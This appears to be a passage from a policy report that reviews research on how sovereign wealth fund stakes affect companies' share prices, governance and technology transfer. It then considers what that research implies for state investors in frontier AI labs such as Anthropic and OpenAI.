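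The method can't show why the price rises. Investors may expect the fund to improve the company, or they may think it has recognised that the shares are underpriced, in which case the price rises even if the fund never influences the company. Chief Investment Officer's *SWFs* describes research by Mietzner, Schiereck and Schweizer that favours the second explanation. They suggest that state funds are good at picking shares, partly because the funds may know what governments are about to do. An Abu Dhabi fund, for example, might know before other investors that its government will become a large customer of a company.

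### Smaller price rises when a state buys

The largest event study, *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015), compared 1,018 purchases of listed shares by 19 sovereign wealth funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial firms. The average three-day abnormal return was 0.84% for purchases by the state funds and 4.82% for purchases by the private firms.

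Much of that gap arises because the private investors bought larger stakes in much smaller companies, whose share prices tend to react more. When the researchers matched 558 state purchases with private purchases of similar stakes in similar companies, the gap shrank to 1.31 percentage points. They call this remainder the sovereign wealth fund discount and attribute it mainly to the risk of political interference.

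Norway's results make that explanation less convincing. Its oil fund made 402 of the purchases, and the researchers consider it better protected from politics than any other fund in the sample. They conclude from their regressions that Norway's purchases carry no discount, but their matched averages imply one of about 1.2 points, almost as large as the 1.39 points they report for the other funds. Investors are unlikely to fear political interference from Norway's fund, so at least part of the discount probably has another cause.

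The companies' later results were also worse. Three years after a state fund invested, annual sales growth had slowed by 8.9 percentage points, while it had risen by 3.4 points at the matched companies. But after two years, growth had slowed by nearly the same amount in both groups, which is hard to explain by steady pressure from a shareholder. Timing may also matter, because almost half of the state purchases took place during banking crises, compared with 4% of the private ones. This left few similar private deals to match them with.

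### Board seats, stake size and the type of state

Several of the funds in the sample, or companies they own, have since invested in AI labs. The political control score runs from 0 to 3 and relies on ratings from 2008.

| Fund | Purchases | Average stake | Purchases that brought a board seat | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | 402 | 0.3% | 0% | 0 |
| GIC (Singapore) | 102 | 7.0% | 3.7% | 1 |
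| Temasek (Singapore) | 196 | 19.1% | 5.9% | 1 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | 66 | 11.0% | 9.9% | 3 |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | 16 | 33.8% | 0% | 2.5 |

State funds took a board seat in 9% of their purchases, compared with 25% for comparable private investors. The funds took seats much more often at home (30% of purchases) than abroad (7%). This fits the idea that state funds stay passive in foreign companies to avoid political opposition and, in the United States, a CFIUS review.

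When a state fund appointed a director, the abnormal return was about 7 points lower, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Larger stakes were associated with a better price reaction for private investors and a worse one for politically controlled funds. The estimated discount was 5.3 points when a fund invested in its own country and about half a point when it invested abroad.

*Taming Leviathan* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, 2019) found that funds from autocratic countries can reduce the discount by signalling that they will be passive. But passivity may also harm companies. *The corporate governance consequences of small shareholdings* (Chen, El Ghoul and colleagues, 2022) studied state funds' foreign purchases of listed shares in 43 countries from 2002 to 2015. The companies' corporate governance scores fell by 3.4% on average, and a common measure of company value fell by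 2%. Only small stakes lowered the scores significantly. The fall was larger when the fund's home country had weaker laws and more corruption than the company's.

Chen and colleagues think managers take advantage of a shareholder who doesn't watch them. This is nearly the opposite of political interference, but both would lower a company's value, so researchers cannot tell from a fall in value which one happened.

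A small stake can also come with a separate deal. In 2009 Mubadala announced that it owned about 0.6% of General Electric and planned to buy more. The next year the two companies put equal capital into a new finance company, partly to develop Abu Dhabi's financial sector and train its citizens. Moody's later described the venture's profitability as modest. Bortolotti and colleagues think General Electric agreed to the venture in return for Mubadala's investment, but they infer this from the circumstances and cite no contract linking the two.

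### Signs that state funds help

Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010) give a more favourable account in *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*, which analyses 227 purchases and 45 sales by state funds. Share prices rose by an average of 1.52% over three days when a fund bought, and fell when one sold. The gain first grew with the size of the stake and then shrank. Their explanation is that a fund with a moderate stake has reason to supervise managers and lobby governments on the company's behalf, while a fund with a very large stake can more easily divert the company's assets to itself.

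They also found that slightly more than half of the companies later experienced at least one event suggesting that the fund was monitoring or influencing them. Such an event might have happened without the fund, so this is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds. Bortolotti and colleagues note that share prices usually rise when any large investor buys, so they compared state funds with private ones. They suspect much of the rise comes from hopes of a takeover. Investors in Anthropic have little reason to expect a takeover unless the founders consent.

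Fernandes, in *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, also reports that companies were better monitored, expanded abroad and could raise more capital after a state fund made a large investment. Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. Fernandes compared companies that had state investors with similar companies that did not, while Bortolotti and colleagues compared state purchases with similar private purchases.

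The research closest to AI startups concerns Chinese government venture funds. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that these funds chose AI companies with weaker early signs of success than private funds did, but that the companies then grew faster. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, 71% of the AI companies that had both kinds of investor got government money first. The government may have helped these companies or may have recognised promising ones early. DeepSeek followed a different pattern, because it was already famous when the state's AI fund bought a 0.28% stake.

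### Whether technology flows to the investor's country

Governments also worry that a foreign investor will learn from the company it invests in. The best recent evidence concerns corporations rather than state funds. *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2024) traced investments in US startups by 344 companies from 32 countries between 1976 and 2015. For each country, it compared a technology field that the country's companies had invested in with a similar field that they had not.

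After the first investment, the country's patent applications in that field rose by 17% relative to the comparison field, and its citations of patents in the field rose by 31%. The two fields had not differed significantly in the previous five years, which makes it less likely that the country was already pulling ahead. The effects were larger in fields that depend on basic research and in fields where the US government had ordered some patents kept secret.

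The paper calls these results correlations, because a country that had decided to catch up in a field might both invest in startups and do more research of its own. The US startups in these fields also patented more, perhaps because foreign money let them expand. So a government that blocks these investments to protect technology may also slow its own startups.

These findings apply most directly to an investor that can use what it learns. MGX's founding partner, G42, develops AI, while GIC only invests. Patents are also a poor measure of what a lab has to lose, since labs keep many training methods secret instead of patenting them. A leak of those methods might never appear in patent data.

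Corporate investors may also change the startups they fund. The OECD's *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026) reports that startups with corporate investors patent less after the investment than similar startups with ordinary venture capital, but that other inventors cite their patents more.

### The Santiago Principles

In 2008 a group of state funds responded to these worries by agreeing on the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary guidelines on governance, disclosure and investment. A fund that follows them should invest on financial grounds and publish any other aims that affect its decisions. It should not use privileged information from its government to compete with private investors.

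Nobody can enforce the code. IFSWF's *Santiago Principles* presents this as a strength because it let countries with very different legal systems take part. It also says that precise measures of compliance remain proprietary, so outsiders have to judge compliance for themselves. Behrendt (2010) found that only four of 26 signatories were close to following every principle, and that funds from more democratic countries complied more fully. In the 16 years since, many funds have begun to publish more.

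The most current public ratings come from Global SWF, which scores 200 state investors each year. They are not an audit of the Santiago Principles. According to EnterpriseAM, the score weights 25 yes-or-no criteria equally, and ten of them concern governance. A fund that met every criterion except those ten would score 60%, which was the average in 2026.

Saudi Arabia's PIF and Singapore's Temasek both scored 100% on Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard* (2025). Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and ADQ scored 92% and 72%, according to EnterpriseAM. Temasek again scored 100% on Global SWF's *2026 GSR Scoreboard* (2026), but no Gulf fund did. This may not mean PIF became less open, because Global SWF changed three of its criteria that year.

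A fund can score well on governance and reporting and still be under close political control, because disclosure alone does not make managers independent. Mubadala scored 92%, but the 2008 ratings put political control of the fund near the maximum. SWP (2026), a German foreign policy institute, notes that the people who run the Gulf's funds overlap with those who direct policy, which makes financial motives hard to separate from political ones. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is a clear example of this overlap.

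### Investors and labs' safety decisions

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether investors affect an AI lab's safety or release decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) comes closest. It discusses large asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds among the groups that could hold frontier AI to account, but it makes proposals rather than testing what investors have done. It points out that these funds own shares in nearly every large company that uses AI. A fund that owns 0.5% of a lab might therefore have more effect by asking the lab's customers how they check its models than through its stake in the lab.

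Labs' own rules contain little about investors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, under which the chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision to release a model after hearing from a safety group. The passage gives investors no role, but the chief executive also has to raise money, so an investor could still affect a release informally.

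Such influence would be hard to measure because researchers would need to know what an investor asked for and what the lab would otherwise have done. There are also too few labs and major releases for the statistical methods used on listed companies. Internal messages disclosed in court, as in Musk's case against OpenAI, are probably a better source.

### What applies to frontier labs

Bortolotti and colleagues found the smallest discount for purchases like foreign states' stakes in American labs, in which the funds invested abroad and seldom took board seats. The proposed US government stake would be a domestic investment, for which the discount was largest, although non-voting shares would leave officials little room to interfere.

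The labs were private when most state funds invested in them. Bortolotti and colleagues expect political pressure to be stronger in private companies than in listed ones because fewer outsiders are watching, but they had no data to test this. Many such deals are secret, and Euronext's *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities, study finds* quotes a researcher who calls the investments his study tracked only "the tip of the iceberg".

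The labs also needed the money. Only 13% of the state purchases in the 2015 study gave the company new capital, while most of the large funding rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic did. New capital can help a lab far more than an investor buying existing shares, and it gives the investor more leverage if the lab will need another round.

A listed company usually can't choose its shareholders, but the labs could. A lab with many willing investors can turn away a fund that wants control, as Liang did at DeepSeek by offering most investors non-voting shares. Studies of listed companies therefore probably overstate how much state funds can interfere through their shares in a popular lab. They are much less informative about separate contracts for data centres or services.

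Anthropic's listing makes an event study possible for the first time. Researchers could use the dates of state funds' 13F filings, as the 2015 study did for Norway's purchases. However, a study of one company would prove very little, and Anthropic's shares moved so much in their first week that an effect of one or two points would have been undetectable.

These studies measure value to shareholders, so even a reliable result would answer only part of the question. If a government used its shares to delay an unsafe model, the lab's share price and sales growth would probably fall, and an economist using these methods would count that as harm from political interference.
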